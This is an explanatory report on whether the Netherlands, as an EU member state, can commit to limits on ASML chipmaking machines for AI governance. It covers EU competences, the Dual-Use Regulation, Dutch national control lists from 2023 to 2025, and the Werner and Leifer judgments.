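# What the Netherlands can promise on AI and chip limits as an EU member state

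## Who decides on trade, security and AI rules in the European Union

The Netherlands is one of the 27 member states of the European Union. It is also home to ASML, the only company in the world that makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Those chips train and run today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so governments that wanted to limit AI by international agreement, for instance by setting how many advanced chips the world should make, would need Dutch cooperation at some point.

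A Dutch promise to limit chipmaking machines would depend on how power is divided between the EU and its member states, as well as on domestic politics. A similar promise from Washington or Tokyo would depend mostly on whether the legislature went along and whether the next government kept it. EU member states have transferred part of their lawmaking power to the Union, including power over trade policy, and a government cannot keep a promise it no longer has the power to carry out. They have kept other powers, above all over national security. A chipmaking machine is both an export and a possible security risk, and much of the disagreement about who decides is about which of those descriptions should count.

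### Lithography machines and ASML

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern through an optical system onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface, and repeats the exposure across the whole disc (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Each chip needs many patterned layers, and other equipment processes the wafer between exposures. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate chips.

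The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine the pattern can be. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, machines for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography use laser light of 248 or 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the better ones print features as small as 38 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres, more than 14 times shorter. To make this light, the machine flattens a falling droplet of molten tin, about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, with a laser pulse, then uses a stronger pulse to vaporise it into a plasma that emits EUV light. It does this 50,000 times a second.

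The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. Chipmakers can use them to make more advanced chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Arguments about export controls therefore concern this older generation of machines as well as the newer one.

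ASML sells chipmaking machines, not chips. Its customers include TSMC of Taiwan, which produces the AI processors that Nvidia and others design, and the makers of the memory chips that work alongside them. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* reports sales of €32.7 billion, including 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines, and names growth in AI as a main driver. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports third-quarter 2026 sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML expects sales of between €44 billion and €45 billion for the full year, over a third more than in 2025.

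ASML makes few machines, and for chip limits their number matters more than the company's revenue. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 immersion DUV machines. It planned to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. By October it was telling investors that even these increases would not meet demand. The world's supply of new standard EUV machines in 2027 should therefore be about 85, all from ASML. These machines are much easier to count than the millions of chips they help to make, which is a large part of the appeal of limiting chips through the machines.

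ASML's position is stronger in EUV, where it has no competitor, than in immersion DUV. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a prototype of an EUV light source and promises to commercialise it within three to five years. But a light source is only one component, and the experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Nikon of Japan already makes immersion DUV machines, and in July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun to produce them in China. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that building a handful of machines is a long way from building ones that work reliably in mass production, so the effect on ASML's sales may be slight for now. Still, the value of Dutch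 consent to a DUV limit is likely to shrink with time, while the Netherlands looks indispensable to an EUV limit for years.

China is also an important customer for ASML, accounting for roughly 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company expects a share of about 20% for the whole year. A limit aimed only at China would therefore affect about a fifth of ASML's sales, rather than all of them as a worldwide limit would.

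### What the Union decides and what the states kept

Competence is the legal power to make rules on a subject. The Union has only the competences that its member states have given it in two treaties of equal rank, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), and the states keep all other competences.

In areas of exclusive competence, only the Union may legislate and adopt binding acts under Article 2(1) TFEU. A member state may do so only if the Union empowers it or to carry out Union law. Article 3(1), in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), lists five such areas. Four have little to do with chips: the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro countries and the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy. The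 fifth is the common commercial policy, which is the Union's trade policy towards the rest of the world. Article 207 defines its scope, which includes tariffs, trade agreements, foreign direct investment and, explicitly, export policy.

The Netherlands can still control some exports because Article 2(1) lets member states legislate in areas of exclusive Union power if the Union empowers them, and the Union has done so. Without that exception, The Hague would seem to have no say over the sale of a lithography machine to a factory in Taiwan or China, which is plainly an export. The Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, governs exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It allows a member state, on certain grounds, to require licences for items missing from the common EU list, as the Netherlands has done for some chipmaking machines. The rival camps disagree about whether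 the Netherlands always had the power to keep such a national control list or has it only because the Union grants it.

Under a less familiar rule in Article 3(2), only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could "affect common rules or alter their scope", among other cases. Once enough EU law exists on a subject, member states can therefore lose the right to sign treaties on it, even where they may still pass domestic laws.

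Other competences are shared. Article 4 TFEU makes this the default and lists the main shared areas, starting with the internal market. Under Article 2(2), both the Union and the member states may legislate in a shared area, but the states may do so only to the extent that the Union has not, a limit lawyers call pre-emption. How much the states can still regulate depends on how completely EU law covers the subject. If the Union repeals its rules, the states can legislate again.

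AI belongs mostly here, although neither treaty mentions it. Article 114 TFEU lets the Union bring national laws closer together so that the internal market can work. The Union used it as the main basis for the AI Act of 2024, reasoning that 27 sets of national AI rules would split the market. A second article, on data protection, supports the Act's limits on police use of biometric identification. The Act therefore treats an AI system primarily as a product that should move freely within the Union under one set of rules. The same applies to the general-purpose models behind chatbots, which the Act covers in a separate chapter.

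Under Article 4(2) TEU, the Union must respect the essential functions of the state, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act therefore does not apply to AI systems that states or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 346 TFEU contains a narrower exception. It allows a member state to take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests where these are connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. This exception covers military products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958. It suits tanks better than lithography machines, which make chips that may have civilian or military uses.

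These articles contain no rule for classifying a measure that restricts trade for security reasons. Governments, the Commission and academic lawyers can offer interpretations, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding one.

### How the Union makes a law

Most EU laws, including those under Article 114 and the framework laws of trade policy under Article 207, go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes the law, and with few exceptions only it may do so. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, which has one minister from each member state, then work out their own amendments. Both must approve the same text before it becomes law. Their negotiators usually reach a deal early, in private meetings with the Commission called trilogues, though the procedure allows for two readings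 and then a conciliation committee.

The EU often legislates through regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The AI Act and the Dual-Use Regulation are both regulations, so ASML has to obey them even though the Dutch parliament hasn't passed them. A directive, by contrast, sets a goal that each national parliament must turn into law.

A Dutch minister's role begins well before the vote. After the Commission publishes a proposal, the Dutch cabinet sends the Dutch parliament an assessment, and members of parliament can press the minister on it before each Council meeting. Civil servants from the 27 governments go through the text article by article in a working party. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels then deal with most of the remaining issues, usually leaving only the hardest points for the ministers. A government that wants a particular sentence in an EU law does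 best to find allies while the officials are still drafting.

Finally, the ministers vote, and a qualified majority is usually enough. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation this way, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. When the proposal comes from the Commission, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, must vote in favour. An abstention counts as a vote against.

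The Netherlands has about 4% of the Union's population, so it cannot stop much by itself. Together with Germany and France it represents some 38%, enough to keep the other side below the 65% needed to pass a law. But a blocking minority must include at least four member states, so the three would still need one more country, of any size. A law also fails if 13 governments vote against it or abstain, because the remaining 14 fall short of the 15 required.

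Once passed, a law also binds the governments that voted against it. Some fields still require unanimity, most relevantly foreign and security policy, where a single minister can generally block a decision such as a new round of sanctions. The Netherlands has no such veto on trade or the internal market. It can use its vote and its diplomacy to support a limit on chipmaking machines, but it cannot guarantee a negotiating partner that the Union will adopt one or never relax it.

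### Four kinds of limit

"Limiting chips" can mean quite different things. The differences matter in law, and they matter to ASML.

EU export control relies mainly on licence requirements, which oblige exporters to get permission before an item leaves. These requirements set no numerical limit on exports. The authorities review applications individually or in groups and may in principle approve all or none of them. Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation is the common list of items that need a licence to leave the Union. It incorporates the lists that states agree in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, as the Dutch government's *Legislation, treaties and international agreements on the export of strategic goods* explains with reference to the regulation's 2009 predecessor. Licence requirements can cover software, technology and technical help as well as machines.

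An export quota sets a limit in advance, such as ten EUV machines a year to a given country or to all countries outside the Union combined. The government might administer it through licences, refusing every application after the tenth even if the buyer is harmless. Only machines leaving the Union count as exports, so one sent from Veldhoven to a chip factory in Ireland or Germany would not count towards the quota.

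An output cap limits production, whoever the buyer is. A cap on machines that froze ASML at its 2026 capacity would allow around 65 standard EUV and 130 immersion DUV machines a year and would rule out the growth planned for 2027. A cap on advanced AI chips would mainly affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Neither cap is simple to define. ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nordqvist, and upgrades can raise the number of wafers an old machine processes. A cap that counted only new machines would therefore still let chipmakers increase output through upgrades. Restrictions on servicing could prevent some of that increase, so the broader term "equipment limit" covers any restriction on the sale, export or servicing of chipmaking machines.

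A cap on AI training would restrict how hardware is used rather than the hardware itself. It might forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a chip performs. The AI Act already uses such a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models above that threshold have extra duties, whereas a cap would ban training above its limit. The cap would bind companies that train models and perhaps the data centres that rent them computing power, but no Dutch company in either group is comparable to ASML. The closest Dutch link is ASML's own stake of about 11% in the French model developer Mistral AI, which it bought in 2025.

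## The case that Dutch export controls are a national decision

The Netherlands has so far limited sales of chipmaking machines only through licence requirements, not quotas or caps. Dutch ministers present these requirements as their own decision. If they are right, the Dutch government does not need to ask the EU before promising other governments that it will control exports of the machines from the Netherlands.

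### Why ministers claim the decision

Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, defended this position in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, on 22 November 2022. Six weeks earlier, the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Marieke Koekkoek of the pro-European party Volt asked whether the Netherlands should face Washington as part of the EU. According to the record of question time (*Vragenuur*), Schreinemacher answered that exports of dual-use goods and weapons are ultimately "a national competence", and that the cabinet therefore decides on them.

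Her main reason was security. She called a new restriction a Dutch judgement about Dutch national security, and did not accept that it would be a step towards the Americans. Reinette Klever, a later minister from a different party, gave a similar reason for an extension in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024): "I've made this decision for reasons of security." The EU treaties support this reasoning up to a point, because they leave national security to each member state. If a machine from Veldhoven helped to make chips for a hostile missile programme, the Dutch cabinet would have to answer for it in parliament.

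Ministers also stress that the technology is Dutch. When the first controls came out, the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) referred to an "extra responsibility" that comes with the country's leading position. Schreinemacher had earlier told parliament, more bluntly, that Germany belongs to the network of companies around ASML but does not have the technology itself. She said that if the Netherlands put DUV lithography "in a basket" with other European interests and the EU then negotiated with Washington, the technology might be given away. Her worry is understandable, because the same debate dealt with American subsidies for green industry, which troubled many European governments, and a government without a lithography company might well trade Dutch sales for relief from those subsidies. But this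 is an argument about economic interests, and she said openly that she wanted to defend those too.

Speed was another reason to act nationally. New controls usually go through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide by consensus. Schreinemacher wrote in a letter to parliament of 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that the Netherlands would submit proposals there, but that consensus was unlikely because Russia is a member and could block them. Waiting for Wassenaar would in effect have let Russia veto new Dutch controls.

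An earlier letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), describes licensing decisions as a national competence within legal frameworks that the member states have agreed in the EU. The strongest version of the ministers' case is therefore that EU law itself leaves these decisions to the Dutch government.

### From Article 9 to a licence

Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows a member state to ban exports of dual-use items not listed in Annex I, or to require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. The EU rewrote the regulation in 2021 so that public security explicitly includes preventing terrorism, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021). The two main grounds predate the rewrite, so member states had this power well before the dispute over chip machines.

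The member state must notify the Commission and the other governments of the measure without delay, giving its precise reasons and a description of the items. The Commission publishes the measure in the EU's Official Journal, along with a compilation of all national control lists in force. Under Article 9, the Commission cannot veto a list and the other governments do not vote on it. The lack of an approval step is the best legal evidence for the ministers' view. If the Commission thought a Dutch list went beyond Article 9, it would have to take the Netherlands to the Court of Justice.

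Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree (*Besluit strategische goederen*, 2024) allows a Dutch minister to ban exports of unlisted dual-use goods or require a licence for them, on grounds of public security or human rights. The decree already contained this article in 2015, when it still referred to the EU's 2009 regulation. The minister acts by ministerial order, which takes effect after publication in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. Parliament can question the minister about an order but does not have to vote on it.

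The decree covers physical goods. Companies increasingly send advanced software and technology abroad electronically, so in 2024 the cabinet proposed a matching power in the Strategic Services Act. In its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, the cabinet told parliament that it could already control such transfers, but that the change would provide a cleaner legal basis and make violations easier to prosecute.

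Once an item is on the national control list, the exporter needs a licence for each destination outside the EU. The exporter applies to the customs service's Central Import and Export Office (CDIU in Dutch). According to the law firm Bird & Bird (2023), the application covers the goods, the consignee, the end user and the end use, and the office may also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications or a statement from the end user. CDIU issues licences on behalf of the minister for foreign trade, and the Foreign Ministry directs its work in this field.

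Licensing officials assess each application separately. According to Schreinemacher's December 2022 letter, they consider the product's properties and capabilities, the end user and the country of destination. They use public and confidential sources, including reports from the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services. Article 15 of the Dual-Use Regulation also requires them to consider international commitments, national foreign and security policy, and the risk that the buyer will divert the item to another use.

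The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it later. Under the order for chipmaking equipment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), considerations of national foreign and security policy are sufficient grounds for withdrawal, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. The Dutch government can therefore tighten its policy towards a customer after approving a sale, as long as the machine has not yet been exported.

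### Exports from other member states

A Dutch list covers only exports from the Netherlands, and delivering a machine to a chip factory in Germany does not count as an export. If the factory later sells the machine to a buyer in China, the Dutch controls do not apply to that sale either.

Article 10, which the EU added in 2021, is meant to deal with this problem. Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* sets out the article's two conditions. Another member state must already require a licence for the item under its national control list, and the exporter's own authority must have told the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. The exporter then needs a licence from its own authorities. In the German example, Berlin could stop the sale by sending the factory such a notice, even though no German control list includes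 the machine.

But the German authority does not have to require a licence. *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, explains that member states may require licences for items on each other's lists, in which case the Finnish authority informs the exporter. If the German authority does nothing, the machine can leave without a licence, unless some other control applies. The Dutch government can do little more than share intelligence with its German counterpart and ask it to act.

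Schreinemacher acknowledged the weakness in March 2023. She wrote that only a few countries have this equipment, so many member states would see no immediate reason to copy the Dutch requirement, and that nobody had yet used the new article. Her reasoning works better for new machines than for used ones. ASML is based in the Netherlands, but factories elsewhere in the Union have its machines, and the owners may want to sell them one day. The gap is probably small now, but it would matter more if a strict limit on new machines drove up the price of second-hand ones.

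The Commission has been more concerned about national lists multiplying. In a white paper on export controls, it warned of a European patchwork, according to the Dutch cabinet's response in the parliamentary papers. Its first compilation of national lists, in October 2023, contained those of Spain and the Netherlands (European Studies Unit, *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*, 2023). The latest adds Finland's (Lester, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Spain controls quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, while Finland controls high-performance chips, including the graphics processors used for AI. None of the three lists binds exporters in the other 24 member states unless their own authorities act.

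Member states also differ in how they use the other options in the regulation. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) shows that 16 of the 27 require a licence for an unlisted item as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect certain military uses or a link to weapons of mass destruction. The 16 include Belgium, where the rule applies only in Flanders and Wallonia, but not the Netherlands. Member states therefore have real discretion, and the Dutch government has not always used it to be stricter than its neighbours.

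### The Dutch measures, 2020 to 2026

On 18 December 2020 the cabinet adopted a framework for assessing exports of semiconductor technology and informed parliament in confidence. Schreinemacher made the framework's three goals public in her letter of 1 December 2022. The Netherlands wanted to keep its goods from contributing to undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction; to avoid undesirable strategic dependencies; and to preserve "Dutch technological leadership and Western standards". By March 2023 the cabinet had dropped the reference to Western standards and was describing the dependencies as long-term.

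The March letter also announced a national control list that would cover a few technologies in which the Netherlands leads, including the most advanced immersion DUV lithography. Schreinemacher promised to choose the technologies with surgical precision. She wrote that talks with foreign partners, whom she did not name, had contributed to the decision.

The order followed on 30 June and took effect on 1 September 2023. It required licences for immersion DUV machines above a certain level of precision and for several kinds of equipment that deposit thin films on the wafer. It also covered pellicles, the membranes that keep dust off the patterned mask in an EUV machine, and the equipment to make them. It controlled specially designed parts, software and technology for all these items too. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, as Schreinemacher had told parliament, and Koekkoek pointed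 out in the same debate that none could go to China, which shows that a licence requirement can work as a complete ban for one country.

The explanatory note to the order justifies it on grounds of public security. Chips made with this equipment "can make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications", in the translation by Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023), and can help to develop weapons of mass destruction. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that, from a "very limited number" of unnamed companies. Computable (2023), a Dutch technology magazine, identified two: ASML and ASM International, a maker of deposition equipment in Almere. The ministry put the administrative cost to business at no more than €334,000 initially and €54,000 a year after that.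 Any serious cost would come from sales lost if the ministry refused licences, which it did not estimate.

Klever extended the list to less precise immersion DUV machines on 7 September 2024, one day after publishing the change. The explanatory note to the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (Staatscourant, 2024) predicts nine extra applications at first and five a year later, again from very few companies. One licence can cover several machines for the same customer, so these forecasts do not show how many machines the government expected to control.

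A second extension, set out in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It mainly added equipment for other steps in chipmaking. Companies now needed a licence to export certain machines that find defects as small as 21 nanometres, machines that measure whether successive layers line up, and further cleaning and deposition tools. The order also covers software that optimises the masks for DUV lithography. Klever wanted to "maintain control over who gains possession of what technology", according to the Dutch government's announcement. The ministry repeated that very few companies export the equipment, but this time it gave no forecast of applications.

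The 2025 list added equipment designed to raise the number of wafers that a listed DUV machine processes per hour by at least 1%. This addition bears directly on a limit on chip output, because since April 2025 the Dutch government has been able to refuse such upgrades to buyers outside the EU.

The Dutch list became shorter in November 2025, after the Commission added many of the list's items to Annex I. The Commission had also added everything on a second Dutch list, which had covered other dual-use items since October 2024. The Netherlands therefore repealed the second list and removed the duplicate entries from the first. The change applied from 15 November, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), and customs converted existing licences into licences under the EU list. The most precise immersion DUV machines,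 the EUV pellicles and some deposition equipment moved to Annex I. The less precise DUV machines, throughput upgrades, inspection and measuring equipment, and mask software stayed on the Dutch list.

### A Chinese chipmaker orders a machine

Suppose a chipmaker in Shanghai orders an immersion DUV machine from ASML today. ASML has to check two technical properties to find out which list applies.

The first is the smallest feature that the machine can print. The Dutch order calculates it with a simple formula:

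smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, for which the formula gives about 36 nanometres. The Dutch controls apply at 45 nanometres or less. With 193-nanometre light, meeting that threshold takes an aperture of at least 1.07, and no lens can exceed 1 with air between it and the wafer. The formula therefore separates immersion machines, which fill that gap with water, from the older "dry" ones.

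The second property is overlay, which is how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with one that it has already printed on the same wafer. Small errors matter a great deal when a chipmaker exposes one layer several times. The controls divide immersion machines by their maximum overlay error:

| Maximum overlay error | Before 1 September 2023 | From 1 September 2023 | From 7 September 2024 | Since 15 November 2025 |
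|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | No list | Dutch list | Dutch list | Annex I |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | No list | No list | Dutch list | Dutch list |
| Above 2.40 nm | No list | No list | No list | No list |

In August 2024, ASML could have shipped a machine with an overlay error of 1.8 nanometres without a Dutch licence, unless the authorities had intervened in that case. On 7 September the same shipment needed a licence, even if the customer had signed the contract months before, because the requirement applies to the export, not the sale. Because the machine is on the Dutch list, ASML must apply to CDIU for the licence.

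Officials would then want to know what the factory makes and for whom. A maker of chips for household appliances would raise fewer concerns than a supplier of the Chinese armed forces, but officials would also consider whether it might pass the machine on to such a supplier or use it to make more advanced chips. The framework's other two goals could also count against the sale, for instance if it helped China build a competitor to Dutch industry. Officials could refuse the export or approve it, with or without conditions on the machine's delivery and use. Although the order applies to every country outside the EU, an application to export to Taiwan could have a very different result.

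If the overlay error were 1.3 nanometres, the machine would be on Annex I and EU law would require the licence. ASML would still apply to CDIU, and Dutch officials would still decide. But while the Dutch minister can still remove the 1.8-nanometre machine from control by signing another order, the minister can no longer do this for the 1.3-nanometre one. A government that wanted a lasting Dutch commitment might therefore prefer the machine to be on the EU list, even though that gives the Dutch government less freedom.

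Neither list requires a licence for a machine with an overlay error above 2.40 nanometres. The authorities could still require a licence under Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation if they told ASML that the machine might serve certain military purposes or a programme for weapons of mass destruction. Their concern would have to be about that specific export, and a general policy of slowing Chinese chipmaking would not be enough.

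### Whether a worry about advanced AI would qualify

In its answers to parliament on the 2024 bill, the cabinet said that export control rules "are European" and that the minister can impose a ban or a licence requirement only where the Dual-Use Regulation provides for it. National controls are the exception. This differs considerably from Schreinemacher's plain statement that the cabinet decides. It also weakens the claim that national security lets the Netherlands act as it chooses, because a government that relied on the treaties alone would not need Article 9.

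Two of the three strategic goals fit Article 9 poorly. Protecting Dutch technological leadership is economic policy unless losing it would endanger security, and a strategic dependency is not always a security threat. The ministerial orders avoid this problem by citing public security. Officials then return to the broader goals when they assess individual applications, where Article 15 lets them take foreign and security policy into account. A company that lost a sale could reasonably ask whether the Netherlands had controlled the machine for one reason and refused the licence for another.

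Some worries about AI would easily fit the grounds for national controls. The existing orders rest on the military use of advanced chips, and AI for targeting, battlefield surveillance or cyberattacks is a military use. In the same answers on the 2024 bill, the cabinet named AI software among the technologies it might need to control and mentioned threats to vital infrastructure. A fear that terrorists would use AI to plan attacks would also qualify if the government could show how the export contributed to the danger. If a state used AI chips to monitor and persecute a minority, the Netherlands could invoke human rights.

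A general worry about AI is harder to fit under Article 9. If the cabinet wanted to slow the supply of chips to every developer, friendly or hostile, because it believed AI was advancing too fast for anyone to control, it would have some arguments. Public security is a broad term, and the Court of Justice read it generously in its Werner and Leifer judgments of 1995, although those cases also support the view that export controls belong to the Union. The explanatory note to the 2023 order refers to other significant consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies "in the long term". The D66 member Alexander Hammelburg had already asked for a criterion on security five, ten or twenty years ahead, according to a later letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers. Finland's list also shows that a member state can use Article 9 for AI chips, though not that it can do so because of AI risk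 in general.

A worry about AI as such is hard to connect to a particular export. Dutch officials assess buyers and uses, and this worry would give them no reason to treat one buyer differently from another, so they would have to refuse everyone or approve everyone. Article 9 allows an outright ban, but a ban on exports would leave factories in Germany and Ireland free to buy the same machines. If advanced chips were dangerous wherever they were made, a judge might wonder why the measure stopped at the Union's border. The ministry called the 2023 controls and the April 2025 extension proportionate in view of the security risks of uncontrolled exports and the exceptional Dutch position in the chip supply chain. It also noted that they affected only a small share of the companies' products, which would not be true of a worldwide stop.

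Article 9 applies only to items that are not on Annex I, the EU control list. It therefore does not cover EUV machines and the most precise immersion DUV machines, which are on that list and matter most for advanced AI chips. To block their export, the Dutch government would have to refuse licences under the rest of the regulation, and a blanket refusal would be hard to reconcile with a system built on individual assessment. The cabinet would have a stronger case if it described specific harms, such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and explained which exports made them more likely. ASML or a customer whose order was blocked could challenge the reasoning in a Dutch court, and that court could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret public security when the threat involves AI.

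## The case that export controls on chip equipment belong to the Union

In two judgments of 17 October 1995, the Court of Justice treated export controls that governments had imposed for security reasons as trade policy, which is an exclusive power of the Union. Supporters of common EU controls base their legal case on these judgments. They also argue on practical grounds that separate national lists are easy to evade and leave individual governments exposed to foreign pressure.

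### Werner and Leifer

In 1991 the German company Fritz Werner applied for a licence to export a vacuum furnace to Libya, where it had installed a repair shop with a foundry about ten years earlier. That September, Germany added such furnaces to its control list for exports to Libya because the government feared they would serve the Libyan missile programme. The authorities refused the licence and Werner went to court. These facts are from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995).

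The administrative court in Frankfurt suspected that the refusal had more to do with Germany's reputation than with its security. It asked whether the common commercial policy covers only measures with commercial aims, or also trade measures with foreign policy and security aims. Under the narrower reading, a government could take an export control out of EU trade policy by citing security, roughly as Schreinemacher did in parliament in 2022.

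The judges chose the broader reading. They looked at a measure's effect, so a rule that prevents or restricts exports is trade policy even if its purpose is security. Otherwise each member state could decide the scope of the common trade policy according to its own foreign policy, and the resulting differences would disturb trade within the Community, the Union's predecessor. Because the states had transferred full responsibility for trade policy to the Community, they could adopt national measures only if the Community had specifically authorised them.

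EU law nonetheless let Germany require the licence. A 1969 regulation made exports free in principle but allowed member states to restrict them on grounds including public security. The European Court of Justice held that public security covers both internal and external security, and that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can affect a state's security. The Court also agreed with its Advocate General that it was becoming harder to separate one state's security from that of the international community. A Dutch cabinet that feared the worldwide effects of AI could cite that remark in its favour. But the Court was discussing goods with military uses, and it left the Frankfurt court to decide whether the exception applied.

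The other judgment, Leifer, arose from a criminal case against three exporters. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says in a footnote that, under this judgment, the nature of dual-use goods cannot take them outside the common commercial policy. After the two judgments, a Dutch minister cannot avoid EU trade law by arguing that a control serves security or that a lithography machine has military uses.

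### A permission the Union could narrow

Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which allows national control lists, now permits national export controls on chipmaking machines, as the 1969 regulation did for Werner's furnace. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) is based entirely on Article 207(2) TFEU, the treaty's trade article. Parliament and the Council could therefore amend Article 9 through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Netherlands would have no veto. They might, for instance, limit national lists to a fixed period or make each one subject to the Commission's approval.

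The Union camp's best answer to the ministers is that the Dutch power to control unlisted machines, which the Dutch government has used several times, comes from an EU law that other governments can help to rewrite.

Member states did not always accept that export controls belong to the Union. In 1994, less than a year before the Werner judgment, the recitals of the EU's first dual-use regulation placed the content of the control lists "within the competence of the Member States". The lists were in a separate foreign policy decision until 2000, when the Union put the common list into a trade regulation.

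Dutch ministers can fairly object that the treaty clause making national security the sole responsibility of each member state took its present form in 2009, long after the judgments. If the Union deleted Article 9 and a member state then had to allow the export of a plainly dangerous machine to a hostile army, its government could argue that the deletion violated the treaty, and it might well win. The clause is less helpful in ordinary cases, because it was already in force when the Council approved the 2021 regulation under the trade article, and the Dutch government itself cites Article 9 as the basis for its orders.

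### Evasion and outside pressure

The European Commission made the practical case in its January 2024 white paper. Spain, the Netherlands and Lithuania had each adopted a national control list in May and June 2023, and Finland had begun consulting on a fourth in November. The lists had little in common. Spain's included quantum computing and 3D printing, while Lithuania sought to weaken states waging war on Ukraine by banning exports of goods such as aircraft engines and measuring devices.

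The Commission's main worry was what it called forum shopping, in which a controlled product leaves the Union legally through a member state without a similar control. Article 10 is meant to prevent this, but the Commission found that it worked badly. Most member states applied other states' lists, or planned to, only through confidential notices to individual exporters, which can easily miss a company. Some had no basis in national law for a public control. Governments must report the exports they refuse because of another state's list, but not the exports they permit, so the Dutch ministry might never learn that Dutch-controlled equipment had left through another country.

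This problem is older than the dispute over chips. According to a policy brief by CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, the Commission complained in 2011 that one member state might prohibit an export that another freely allowed.

The worry about evasion seems overstated for ASML's largest machines. ASML sells few of them, to customers it knows well, so a Chinese chipmaker could hardly order a new immersion machine through a trading company in another member state without ASML noticing. Used machines, spare parts, measuring tools and software are harder to track. Forum shopping also gives governments a reason not to adopt controls, because their exporters lose sales that companies elsewhere in the Union may pick up.

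The argument about outside pressure fits the Netherlands much better. In the white paper, the Commission wrote that allies may ask a member state with special technology to adopt controls designed around the allies' own interests, and that the countries affected may threaten it with retaliation. The European Parliament's research service took up the argument in 2025 and named ASML, which the Commission had not done in that passage. According to *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a report in the export control trade journal WorldECR, the researchers described how the United States extended its own controls to older ASML machines in October 2023, although the Netherlands had already cooperated on restricting sales to China. Calls for a common European approach then grew.

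Schreinemacher had cited the same pressure in arguing against a common approach, because she feared that other member states would trade ASML's technology away. The Commission was worried about pressure from outside the Union. The Union's larger market would help the Netherlands resist threats from China or the United States, but it would not protect Dutch interests from Germany or France, and those interests would be among many in a common negotiation.

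The consequences of Dutch controls can also fall on the EU. If China challenged a Dutch control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it on behalf of the EU. If China retaliated, the EU would respond with its instrument against economic coercion. Yet the Dutch government does not have to consult anyone before it adopts a control list. The Commission's complaint about this is reasonable even if the controls themselves are sensible.

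### How an item gets onto the EU list

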